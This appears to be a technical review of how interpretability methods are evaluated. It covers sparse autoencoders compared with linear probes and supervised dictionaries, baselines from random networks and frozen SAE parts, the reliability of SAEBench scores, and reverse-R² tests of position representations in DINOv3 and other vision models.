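Demian Till, commenting on Kantamneni and Engels's post, objected to using one layer for every task. A network might represent a concept with a few directions in layer 12 but only indirectly in layer 20. At layer 20, an ordinary probe could still combine many weakly related directions, which a sparse probe can't do. Kantamneni and colleagues had also chosen layer 20 because the baselines did best there. Till suggested adding every method at a range of layers to the quiver. In reply, one person agreed that using a single layer somewhat favours ordinary probes, but doubted that it made much difference.

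Till also argued that a probe on even an ideal SAE might do worse than an ordinary probe. If a concept is the sum of 200 independent and equally important features, the best 16 latents account for only 8% of its variance and the best 128 for 64%, while a linear probe can use all 200. Kantamneni and colleagues' results fit this argument, since AUC rose with the number of latents on almost every dataset. They accept that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. An SAE probe's worse performance is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has learned the wrong features, although it is good evidence against using the SAE to build a classifier.

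*Position* (2025), a paper in defence of SAEs, distinguishes tasks where researchers supply the concept from tasks where they want to discover it. The negative results concern tasks with a supplied concept, and SAEs may still be valuable for discovery, such as finding an unsuspected pattern that predicts a disease. The distinction is reasonable, but SAEs also need to be compared with other methods on discovery tasks. The punctuation cue and the faulty grammar labels were both discoveries that researchers could make with an ordinary probe.

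Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, doesn't count a linear probe as an interpretability method if researchers only use its answers and never examine its direction. In his view, the success of such a probe shows that the task didn't require understanding the network, which counts against interpretability research in general as much as against SAEs. He sees running a probe over other text to find out what it responds to as different, because that helps explain the data. Smith and colleagues replied that the size of the gap still mattered to them, because an SAE that had found the right concepts should at least have come close to the probe's performance.

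### Supervised dictionaries as a ceiling

A linear probe and an SAE are different kinds of object, so a gap in their performance is hard to interpret. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) instead compared SAEs with a dictionary of directions they built from labels. They used sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went out, Tom gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Anna". Earlier research had traced how the network does this and identified three relevant properties: the correct name, the repeated name and which comes first.

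Each value of each property gets its own direction. For example:

u(answer is Anna) = mean activation when the answer is Anna − mean activation over all sentences

The dictionary approximates an activation as the overall mean plus three directions, one for each property. Makelov and colleagues replaced the network's activations with these approximations to check that it could still do the task. They could also change the represented answer from Anna to Mary by subtracting the direction for Anna and adding the one for Mary. They counted an edit as accurate if the network then predicted the same next word as it did with an activation inserted from a sentence where the name was Mary.

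For the SAEs, Makelov and colleagues allowed each edit to change at most two latents and searched for the changes that brought the activation closest to its target. This doesn't require any latent to match one of their directions, so an SAE that divides up the information differently can still do well. But an SAE could get a misleadingly good score if a single latent stood for a whole sentence, since swapping that latent would overwrite everything at once, so they also measured how much of the original activation each edit removed.

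The standard SAEs did much worse than the supervised dictionary. Two newer designs, gated and especially TopK, came close to it, more clearly when the search could use any active latent than when it had to use the latents with the highest F1 for the name or word order being changed. These SAEs were trained only on sentences of this one type. Standard SAEs trained on general web text did even worse at editing, so the results don't show that a general-purpose SAE can come close to the supervised dictionary.

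The supervised dictionary isn't a strict upper limit, because it gives each direction a fixed strength and depends on the chosen properties. Makelov and colleagues tried other sets of properties, but none did better. Their method also requires someone to work out beforehand which properties matter, and this is much harder for ordinary text than for sentences built from a template.

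## Sparse autoencoders with random parts and on untrained networks

Ordinary probes and supervised dictionaries show how far an SAE falls short of the best attainable score. Researchers have also tested how much of an SAE's score requires any learning. They have trained SAEs on networks with random weights to test what the language model's training contributed, and frozen parts of SAEs at random values to test what the SAE's own training contributed.

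Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on several altered versions of each model:

- **Step 0:** the model's own starting weights, before any training.
- **Re-randomised:** random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix.
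- **Re-randomised except embeddings:** the same, but with the trained vectors that represent each token at the input and output.
- **Noise control:** the trained model, with a fresh random vector in place of each input token, so that a word has a different vector every time it occurs.

Matching the variance matters because training changes the size of the weights, which affects how activations grow from layer to layer. On several scores, the re-randomised models were closer to the trained model than the step-0 models were.

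The main score was automated interpretability. A language model reads passages on which a latent is active and describes what they have in common. It then sees passages with some tokens marked and uses the description to judge whether the latent is active on those tokens. This version of the test is called fuzzing. Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents per SAE by AUC, where chance is 0.5.

For the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The randomised versions did relatively worse for the smallest models. Reconstruction scores were also broadly similar for trained and randomised models. The interpretability score also wasn't sensitive to SAE quality. On Pythia-1B, an SAE with only two latents per activation entry and four latents active at a time reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard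 one but had a similar interpretability score.

The noise control is a much weaker baseline than a random network. Activations computed from fresh noise have no relation to the text, so no description of the text could predict them. The control confirms that the test can fail, but it doesn't show what the network's training contributed.

### Latents that detect single words

Many latents of the randomised models respond to a single token. For example, one latent in layer 20 was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Such a latent should be easy to describe, but the language model described this one as representing people or entities with authority over something. A set of detectors, one for each word, would probably do well on the test without any network.

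Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. If a share pᵢ of a latent's total activation falls on token i, the entropy is

−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A latent active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract features. In the randomised models, it was usually lower and didn't rise this way.

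The noise control had high entropy too, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of abstraction. But only the trained model had latents that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions, a difference that the average interpretability score didn't show.

### Why random networks produce readable latents

One explanation is that the input is already a sparse sum of directions and a random network preserves this structure. Suppose an input is x = Dz, where z lists a few active features and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

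Wx = (WD)z

The same features are active, and only their directions have changed. An SAE could therefore find features of the text in a network that has learned nothing about them.

Another explanation is that random networks make their inputs sparser. To test this, Heap and colleagues passed artificial sparse data and random noise through a small network with random weights, and trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs. SAEs needed much less activation to reconstruct the sparse inputs than to reconstruct the noise. This difference was much smaller for the network's outputs, which suggests that they were fairly sparse for both kinds of input. Passing real word vectors through such a network also made them easier to reconstruct sparsely.

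Heap and colleagues don't decide between these explanations, and both could be true. The second can account for good reconstruction, but readable descriptions also require the activations to relate consistently to the text.

### Labels separate trained and untrained models better

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison that seems to conflict with these results. The comparison used SAEs with about 16,000 latents, trained on layer 10 of Pythia-1B before and after the model's own training. SAEs on the trained model scored significantly higher on most measures, especially sparse probing and spurious correlation removal, but only slightly higher on automated interpretability.

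The two studies mostly used different scores. Sparse probing and spurious correlation removal compare latents with labels such as a person's profession or a review's sentiment, while Heap and colleagues tested reconstruction and descriptions. A latent that detects "Stark" is easy to describe but doesn't help recognise a positive review. Tests that used board positions as labels also gave much lower scores for untrained chess and Othello networks.

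Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their interpretability test may explain part of the difference. They used detection, in which the judge sees whole passages without marked tokens and predicts which ones activate the latent. But Heap and colleagues ran a detection test too, and its curves were also similar for trained and randomised models. The studies therefore largely agree on interpretability.

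Detection accuracy also needs a baseline. Each SAEBench test contains ten random passages and four on which the latent is active. A judge that always answered "no" would have an accuracy of about 10/14, or 0.71, so an accuracy of 0.84 is only about 0.13 above the baseline.

Much of the difference in sparse probing may come from the network rather than the SAE. An ordinary probe on the full activations was 94% accurate on the trained Pythia-1B and 84% on the untrained one. The SAEs on the untrained model did about as well as or worse than probes on individual entries of its activations.

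Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) gave the opposite result, with a higher score for the untrained model. This test trains a probe for each of several classes, such as professions, and switches off the latents most important to one class. The score is the drop in accuracy for that class's probe minus the average drop for the others. If the dentist probe's accuracy drops by 12 percentage points and the others drop by 2 on average, the score is 0.10.

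Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing TPP across models, because probes on the untrained network start from a much lower accuracy. Single-word latents may also have an advantage on TPP, because switching off a detector for "dental" would lower the dentist probe's accuracy and barely affect the other probes, even if the network had learned nothing about professions.

### Freezing parts of an SAE

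Korznikov and colleagues, whose SAEs had missed most planted directions in synthetic data, also tested SAEs on two trained language models. They used layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, with 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** each latent keeps a random direction, but the encoder learns when to activate it.
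- **Frozen encoder:** each latent responds to a random direction, and training adjusts only the decoder and the threshold for activation.
- **Decoder held near its start:** each direction can move during training, but its cosine with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

The paper's summary compares fully trained SAEs with baselines on explained variance (0.85 for the trained SAEs and 0.79 for the baseline), interpretability (0.90 and 0.87, though the detailed results give 0.88 for the baseline), sparse probing (0.72 and 0.69) and causal editing (0.72 and 0.73). The baseline score for sparse probing comes from the SAE with a frozen decoder, and the other three come from the one whose decoder was kept near its starting values, so no single baseline achieved all four scores.

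The following results are for one SAE design, BatchTopK, on layer 12 of Gemma, with an average of 160 active latents:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Decoder held near its start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

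Completely freezing parts of the SAE makes reconstruction much worse. With a frozen decoder, the unexplained variance is 0.430, about three times the trained SAE's 0.148, even though the random directions are drawn from a distribution that matches the spread of Gemma's activations. With directions drawn uniformly, the explained variance falls to 0.430, leaving 0.570 unexplained.

Causal editing tests whether researchers can change one fact without changing others. For example, they copy some latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still predicts that its people speak French. The score averages the success of the intended change and the preservation of other facts. An edit that did nothing would score about 0 for the change and about 1 for preservation, for an average of about 0.5.

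On a scale where 0.5 counts as 0% and the 0.87 that Karvonen and colleagues achieved with a supervised method counts as 100%, the trained SAE reaches about 59%. The SAE whose decoder was kept near its initial values reaches 62%, the one with a frozen encoder 38% and the one with a frozen decoder 15%. On layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.54. These similar scores are poor evidence that random parts work as well as trained ones, because none of the SAEs did much better than an edit that changes nothing.

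Korznikov and colleagues write that the baselines match trained SAEs, but in their own significance tests the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. They used three training runs each, which may have been too few to detect a difference in the other 19 comparisons.

The match was closest for JumpReLU SAEs on layer 12, where one-latent probing scored 0.704 with full training and 0.702 with a uniformly random, frozen decoder. On layer 19, the trained version scored 0.813 and the best baseline 0.736. Results from a single layer are therefore weak evidence of how much SAE training helps.

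### Picking the best of 73,728 latents

Even a random dictionary gives one-latent probing many chances to find a useful latent, and a simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose two classes are equally common, the noise is the same in all 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations, and the class averages are ten standard deviations apart. A linear probe along the line between the averages is almost always right. A detector whose direction has a cosine of c with that line is right with probability

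Φ(5c)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. A typical random direction has a cosine of about 0.02 and is right 54% of the time. The best of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of about 0.09 and is right 67% of the time.

Testing on held-out examples removes gains from chance patterns in the training labels, but it doesn't remove this advantage, because a direction that happens to be closer to the concept will also be closer on new examples. The exact figures will differ for real activations, which vary much more in some directions than in others, but this kind of selection can produce a score like the frozen encoder's 0.638.

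Single entries of the activation are a useful baseline here because they need no SAE. Karvonen and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.65 for them on the same layer of Gemma. The trained SAE's 0.721 is about 0.07 higher, and the frozen decoder's 0.692 is about 0.04 higher.

The trained encoder likely explains the high interpretability scores. Interpretability depends on when a latent is active, and the encoder can learn this even when the decoder is frozen or restricted. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. Selection can't explain the high scores, because they averaged these over 200 randomly chosen active latents.

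### Has a restricted decoder learned anything?

A cosine of 0.8 sounds close to the starting point, but it leaves considerable room to learn. In 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction s is almost perpendicular to any given feature direction f. The direction

d = 0.8s + 0.6f

satisfies the restriction and has a cosine of about 0.6 with the feature. This is far above the 0.09 expected from the best of 73,728 random directions.

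Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any latent can reach a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and conclude that this baseline can't align with features beyond chance. But their calculation covers only exact matches, and a direction can be partly aligned with a feature.

They also tried stricter limits. The table compares these with a completely frozen decoder and a fully trained one, all starting from uniformly random directions. The second column, calculated as above, is the cosine that a latent could reach with any chosen direction:

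| Minimum cosine with start | Possible cosine with a feature | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | about 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

A cosine of 0.95 allows each direction to turn by only 18 degrees. This small freedom closes 62% of the gap between the frozen and trained decoders in explained variance and 75% in causal editing, so the objection that the decoder has learned something is right for these two scores. The objection matters less for one-latent probing, which doesn't improve when the directions can move a little.

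The restricted baseline still shows a problem with reconstruction scores. Korznikov and colleagues designed it after noticing that an ordinary JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its directions had barely moved. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compared SAEs trained with different random seeds and found that, with limited compute, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the SAEs' directions were about as similar to each other as those of random dictionaries, to within 1.5%.

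Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of SAEs in general. They recommend training all three baselines on the same data as any new SAE, repeating the training where possible, and comparing each score separately.

### Which SAEBench scores are reliable?

Comparisons with baselines are informative only if the difference is larger than the noise. Chanin ran the SAEBench tests five times on one fixed SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. For two single runs, a difference has to exceed about 3.93 times the standard deviation to be reliable at the 95% level:

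| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-latent probing, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| One-latent probing, original 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

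By this standard, a single comparison couldn't reliably detect the difference between 0.72 and 0.69 in one-latent probing. Training a new SAE adds more variation. The trained BatchTopK SAEs in the frozen-decoder experiment had a standard deviation of 0.026 across three runs, almost as large as the 0.03 gap.

Chanin also tested whether scores improve as an SAE trains. With 500 latents switched off, TPP and spurious correlation removal scores both fell during training, so less trained SAEs scored higher. With 10 latents switched off, spurious correlation removal scores still fell for two of the four SAEs.

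Smaller differences between SAEs were harder to detect. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each, and only seven of 34 scores differed between variants by more than chance would readily explain. Four of those seven scores measured reconstruction, two came from the 113 probing datasets, and one measured causal editing. On the original one-latent probing test, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

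On synthetic data, TPP with 10 latents had a rank correlation of −0.03 with how well SAEs recovered the directions. With 100 latents, the correlation was 0.46 when the test used features that the SAEs were expected to learn and 0.75 when it used features too rare for them to learn. A good measure would have a higher correlation for the features that the SAEs were expected to learn.

For spurious correlation removal, the rank correlation was 0.65 with 10 latents and −0.64 with 500. A perfect artificial SAE also scored low on it. Because of these results, Chanin recommended dropping both this test and TPP. The case against TPP is stronger because it also gave higher scores to SAEs on an untrained network. Spurious correlation removal with few latents did track recovery in the main synthetic test, though not in every variant of it.

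The advice affects earlier conclusions about SAE designs. Karvonen and colleagues had found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on several measures, including these two. They considered spurious correlation removal especially useful because it clearly distinguished between designs, but a score can do that without measuring how well the designs recover features.

A repeatable score can also be misleading. Causal editing scores hardly varied between runs, but they were no higher for a fully trained SAE than for one whose decoder stayed near its random initialization. Chanin couldn't compare these scores with known features because the test requires a real language model. The tests on 113 datasets were the most reliable overall, but nobody has shown that they can distinguish trained SAEs from frozen baselines.

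### Comparing chosen latents with random ones

Researchers who want to interpret particular latents need a baseline for those latents as well as for the whole SAE. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* compares such latents with randomly chosen ones from the same SAE. It studies a small network trained to forecast the implied volatility of options on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Implied volatility is the size of future price swings suggested by option prices.

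The usual methods found five groups of concepts that appeared consistently across random seeds, including moneyness (how an option's agreed price compares with the current market price), interest rates and the earlier skew of volatility across options. Linear probes on the SAE's latents also recovered four market properties other than moneyness, with held-out R² of 0.27 to 0.49.

The study then changed individual latents and measured the effect on the forecast. Changing a moneyness latent had 4.49 times the effect of changing random latents. For the other four groups, the average effect was no larger than the random baseline. Without that baseline, any nonzero effect could have seemed to confirm that the network used the concept.

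The study concludes that the concepts an SAE encodes and those the network uses are distinct populations. This conclusion is too strong, because moneyness passed the test and a concept spread over many latents could matter even if each latent had only a small effect. Changing moneyness and skew latents together also had a larger effect than changing random pairs, with a p-value of 0.03. That is weaker evidence than the moneyness result, because five groups make ten possible pairs. If the study tested all ten and the tests were independent, at least one would have a p-value this low by chance about a quarter of the time.

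## Object positions in vision transformers

SAE latents were easy to describe even in language models with random weights, so easily described latents alone weren't evidence of what a model had learned. Linear probes on image models raise the same problem. Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes on DINOv3, a vision transformer that learned from unlabelled images, to read the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words.

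The probes were accurate, but two very different representations could produce that result. In the first, which Kutluozen and colleagues call a linear world model, the vector h is close to a linear function of the object positions, so changes in position account for most of the variation in h. In the second, a probe can still compute the positions from h, but changes in position account for only a small part of the variation in h.

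### Why linear probes work on random networks

Suppose an image depends on a single number s, such as the horizontal position of a dolphin. In an untrained network, each unit's activation follows an arbitrary curve as s changes, because the network's weights are random. One unit's activation might rise and fall twice as the dolphin crosses the image, and another's might fall steadily. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of these curves. With three units, the sum can approximate s only roughly, but with hundreds of different curves, the probe's weights can be set so that the bends cancel and leave a straight line. Other weights would give s² or almost any other smooth function of s.

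Rahimi and Recht (2007), in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, turned this into a practical method. They passed data through random cosines and trained only a ridge regression on the results, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. On one dataset with 21 inputs, 300 random cosines gave 3.6% error, against 5.5% and 11% for two established methods. But on a dataset of forest types, 5,000 cosines gave 11.6% error, against about 2% for the established methods. They explain that random cosines work well when a smooth function fits the data and worse when a model has to memorise local detail.

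Kutluozen and colleagues prove that an accurate linear readout exists, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of random features d satisfies

d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ)

Here k is the number of factors, K limits the size of each feature, R is larger for factors that are harder to build from such features, and ε is the permitted squared error. Halving ε doubles the number of features required. The theorem doesn't cover how many labelled examples a probe needs to find the readout.

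### Predicting the representation from the factors

To separate the two cases, Kutluozen and colleagues also ran the regression backwards. If s is the list of factors, the reverse R² is

R²_rev = 1 − E‖h − (Ws + m)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where W and m are the weights and offsets that best predict h from s, h̄ is the average of h, and E is the average over inputs. It measures the share of the representation's variance that is linear in the factors. The usual score, which predicts s from h, is the forward R².

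The idea comes from neuroscience. *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) compared image models with neurons in a part of the macaque brain that helps recognise objects. The models explained about half of the variance in the neurons' responses, but often contained units whose responses couldn't be predicted from the neurons. Predictions between two monkeys worked about equally well in both directions, so the method doesn't seem to cause the asymmetry. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the parts of the models that matched the brain predicted human behaviour better.

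For example, suppose h has ten entries, each with variance 1. The first equals a factor s, and the other nine are unrelated to s. A probe can read s from the first entry, so the forward R² is 1. Knowing s predicts only one of the ten entries, so the reverse R² is 1/10 = 0.1.

A low reverse R² is sometimes unavoidable. A linear function of r independent factors can vary along at most r directions, so it can't explain more variance than the r directions with the most variance contain. These directions are the leading principal components. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along them, from largest to smallest, the ceiling is

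C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

In the example, all ten directions have a variance of 1, so the ceiling is also 0.1 and the factor reaches it. If a single unrelated entry of variance 9 replaces the nine unrelated entries, the reverse R² stays at 0.1 but the ceiling rises to 0.9. The factor then reaches only 11% of the ceiling, because the unrelated entry dominates the representation.

Spectral concentration measures whether the leading components follow the factors, regardless of how much variance the components have:

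SC = (R²₁ + … + R²_r) / r

where R²ᵢ is the share of component i's variance that a linear regression on the factors explains. In the version with one unrelated entry of variance 9, that entry is the leading component, so SC is 0.

The last test changes the appearance of the images. Kutluozen and colleagues trained a probe with weights w on one visual style and measured the correlation

ρ = corr(w · (h′ − h̄′), s′)

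on another style, whose vectors and factors are h′ and s′. Subtracting the second style's average vector h̄′ means that the test concerns the probe's directions and not a general shift in the activations.

### A network whose factors are known

Kutluozen and colleagues tried these measures on a small network before applying them to DINOv3. They drew two random numbers, turned them into 256 random cosines and passed the cosines through a two-layer network. They compared untrained networks with networks trained to output the two numbers through a linear readout.

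The untrained network's forward R² was already close to 1 with about 100 units, but its reverse R² levelled off near 0.2. At 1,024 units, the network trained with a penalty on large weights had a forward R² of 1.000 and a reverse R² of 0.99. Without the penalty, the forward R² was the same, but the reverse R² was 0.78. Reading a number from a direction with little variance takes large weights, so the penalty probably led the network to store the two numbers along directions with more variance.

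The untrained network's reverse R² plateaued as the network got wider. We should expect this, because each additional random unit adds, on average, the same mix of variance that is linear in the two numbers and variance that isn't, which leaves the ratio about the same. The 256 cosines that the network received as input already had a reverse R² of 0.25. Kutluozen and colleagues had expected the network's reverse R² to fall towards zero, and attribute the plateau to its finite width.

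The other measures distinguish the trained and untrained networks less well here. The untrained network's two leading components hold only about 25% of its variance, so a reverse R² of 0.2 is roughly 80% of the maximum possible. Its spectral concentration at 1,024 units is 0.71. Scores like these would not be good evidence of training without the untrained network's scores for comparison.

### Reading positions from DINOv3

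For the main test, a program drew 10,000 scenes in each of two styles. Every scene contains four people and two animals, each with a horizontal position and a depth, which gives 12 factors. The animals are a dolphin and a turtle in one style and two horses in the other. The representation is a vector with 768 entries, taken either from an extra token that summarises the image or by averaging the patch vectors.

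| Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R², fixed penalty | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Forward R², tuned penalty | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Share of ceiling (underwater style) | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Cross-style correlation | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The last row uses the average patch vector, and the others use the summary token. Training raises every score, and the reverse R² increases proportionally far more than the forward R². Training also concentrates the variance that the positions explain. In the underwater style, the first 17 principal components contain 90% of it, compared with 55 to 59 in the untrained networks.

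DINOv3 is still far from a linear world model, since the positions explain less than a fifth of its variance. Some of the remaining variance may depend nonlinearly on the positions, and some may represent the direction each person faces or their skin colour, which also varied between scenes but weren't among the 12 factors.

The cross-style result is weaker than the paper suggests. The trained network's correlation fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles, which roughly halves the variance the probe accounts for. Kutluozen and colleagues call the contribution of training style-invariant because the trained network's lead over the untrained one was 0.41 within a style and 0.42 across styles. With the summary token and a tuned penalty, the cross-style correlation was only 0.46, against 0.10 for the untrained network. When they rescaled the probe's predictions to fit the new style,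 the probe's R² was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other.

Results from other networks also limit the conclusion. After training, the cross-style correlation rose from 0.31 to 0.34 in CLIP, which learned from captioned images, and fell from 0.46 to 0.27 in ResNet-50, an older kind of image network. The reverse R² was higher after training in both, and in the other four vision transformers that Kutluozen and colleagues tested on these scenes.

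### The baseline needs tuning too

The two forward rows in the table differ only in how the probes were fitted and tested, mainly in how the ridge penalty was chosen. With a fixed penalty, training seems to add 0.55 to the forward R². When Kutluozen and colleagues chose the penalty by cross-validation for each network, the difference fell to 0.25, almost entirely because the untrained network's score rose from 0.33 to 0.66. Researchers who tune only the main probe, or who use a setting that happens to suit it, can therefore mistake a badly fitted baseline for an effect of training.

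Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, give a formula that explains why one penalty can affect two networks so differently. Along each principal component, ridge regression gives the probe the weight

w = cov / (v + λ/n)

where cov is the component's covariance with the factor, v is its variance, λ is the penalty and n is the number of examples. Without a penalty, the weight would be cov/v, so the penalty multiplies it by v/(v + λ/n). If λ/n is 0.1, a component with a variance of 1 keeps 91% of its weight, while one with a variance of 0.05 keeps only 33%. The untrained networks' activations had 14 to 29 times less variance in total than the trained ones'. Dividing every activation by the same number would lose no information, but a fixed penalty would then shrink the probe's predictions more.

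Unequal baselines have produced even larger errors elsewhere. An earlier paper reported that a lightweight way of adapting two models of EEG recordings (electrical activity of the brain) improved seizure detection by 36.2 and 29.5 AUC points over an ordinary linear probe. Johny and Sankoorikal (2026), in *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, found that the released code adapted a randomly initialised network by default, while the baseline used the trained one. When they started from the trained weights and used the same probe on each model's encoder output, the gains were −0.6 and 0.01 points. Two other gains of about 21 points, obtained with a fixed training recipe for the probe, shrank when they tuned all the probes equally.

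The penalty that gives the best predictions may not give a direction that the network uses. Emneby and colleagues point out that sampling noise gives even irrelevant components a small covariance with the factor, and dividing by a tiny variance turns this into a large weight. In Llama-2-7B, they probed for people's years of birth and then swapped two people's activations along the probe's direction. With an unpenalised probe, the squared error between the model's predicted decade and the intended one was 13.7, the same as with no swap. A heavily penalised probe predicted the birth years less accurately but cut the swap error to 7.1. They measured prediction accuracy on the examples used to fit the probes, so some of the unpenalised probe's accuracy was overfitting.

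### What the pixels already give away

An untrained network isn't always the strictest floor. An appendix by Kutluozen and colleagues reports the same scores for the raw images, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. Averaged over the two styles, with tuned penalties for the networks, they compare as follows:

| Representation | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.995 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
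| Untrained DINOv3 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Trained DINOv3 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

A linear probe reads the positions more accurately from the pixels than from DINOv3. A linear probe can read position from pixels because, if an object is brighter than its background, the sum of pixel brightness weighted by distance from the left edge rises steadily as the object moves right. Each person and animal also stays in its own part of the scene, so the probe doesn't have to tell them apart. In an earlier test with two faces that could appear anywhere, the R² for each factor stayed below about 0.45 even for the trained network.

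Both transformers therefore make the positions harder to read than they are in the image, though the trained one does so less. Training may still produce a more useful representation of position, for example one that depends less on colours. The pixel baseline has no cross-style score, so it can't be compared directly with the trained transformer on this point.

*From Edges to Depth* (2026) trained linear probes to predict the distance of surfaces in photographs of rooms. The average error was 0.0875 with a trained vision transformer and about 0.107 with one that had random weights. The paper describes this as a 23% reduction, although these figures give 18%. It suggests that the random network did well because surfaces near the bottom of an indoor photograph are usually closer to the camera, and the network receives each patch's position as part of its input. A baseline that predicts distance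 from a patch's position alone would test this explanation.

### Benchmarks where the comparison reverses

Kutluozen and colleagues repeated the tests on three standard sets of images generated from known factors. dSprites contains simple white shapes on black, 3D Shapes contains a coloured object in a plain room, and the version of MPI3D they used contains realistic computer renderings of an object on a robot arm. DINOv3's scores, with untrained figures averaged over five random networks, were:

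| Benchmark | Forward, trained | Forward, untrained | Reverse, trained | Reverse, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.40 |

The untrained networks have a higher reverse R² than the trained network on all three. Dividing each score by its ceiling reverses the order only on MPI3D, where the trained network reaches 0.53 of its ceiling and the untrained networks reach 0.42 of theirs.

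These images are simple enough that a few factors explain much of the variation in the pixels. On 3D Shapes, the raw pixels have a reverse R² of 0.84, compared with 0.17 for the drawn scenes. A network that barely changes its input can therefore score highly without learning anything. The untrained networks also had most of their variance along a few directions. A high reverse R² is necessary for a linear world model of the chosen factors, but it isn't evidence that training produced one.

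The result also depends on how researchers express the factors. Suppose a network represents an angle θ perfectly as the two entries cos θ and sin θ. If the factor is the pair (cos θ, sin θ), the reverse R² is 1. If the factor is the number θ, spread evenly from −180 to 180 degrees, a linear fit on θ explains none of the variance in cos θ and only about 61% of the variance in sin θ, so the reverse R² is 0.30.

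Kutluozen and colleagues coded the factors in three ways, and the choice of coding changed whether the trained or the untrained networks had the higher reverse R² in two of the six combinations of network and benchmark. For DINOv3 on 3D Shapes, the trained network scored 0.56 lower than the untrained networks when cyclic factors were coded as a sine and a cosine, but 0.08 higher when every factor was a single number. Colours probably explain much of this change, because hues form a circle. For CLIP on MPI3D, the trained network scored 0.06 higher with the sine and cosine coding and 0.21 lower with single numbers.

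The results on photographs of celebrities were closer to those for the drawn scenes. With 40 yes/no attributes as the factors, DINOv3 and CLIP reached 0.28 to 0.36 of their ceilings, and untrained networks reached 0.07 to 0.11. DINOv3's forward R² with the summary token was 0.39, compared with 0.07 without training, but Kutluozen and colleagues used a fixed penalty for this test. The earlier rise from 0.33 to 0.66 suggests that tuning the penalty could narrow this gap too.

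### What a low reverse score can miss

A network may store a feature faithfully even when the reverse R² for it is low. If one entry holds the feature with a variance of 0.01 and the other entries have a total variance of 0.99, the reverse R² is 0.01 even though a probe reads the feature perfectly. Later layers could also read it by giving that entry a large weight. Spectral concentration would also be low. Features that follow a curve have the same problem, as the angle example shows. Overlapping features can also make forward probes fail, as they did with planted directions.

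*IRIS* (2026) used probes to predict the orientation of striped patterns. The probes predicted the sine and cosine of twice the angle, because stripes look the same after half a turn. The probes' R² was above 0.95 in every layer of every vision transformer tested, including layers where orientation was no longer the main factor determining which images had similar representations. The similarity measure therefore does not show that those layers had lost the orientation.

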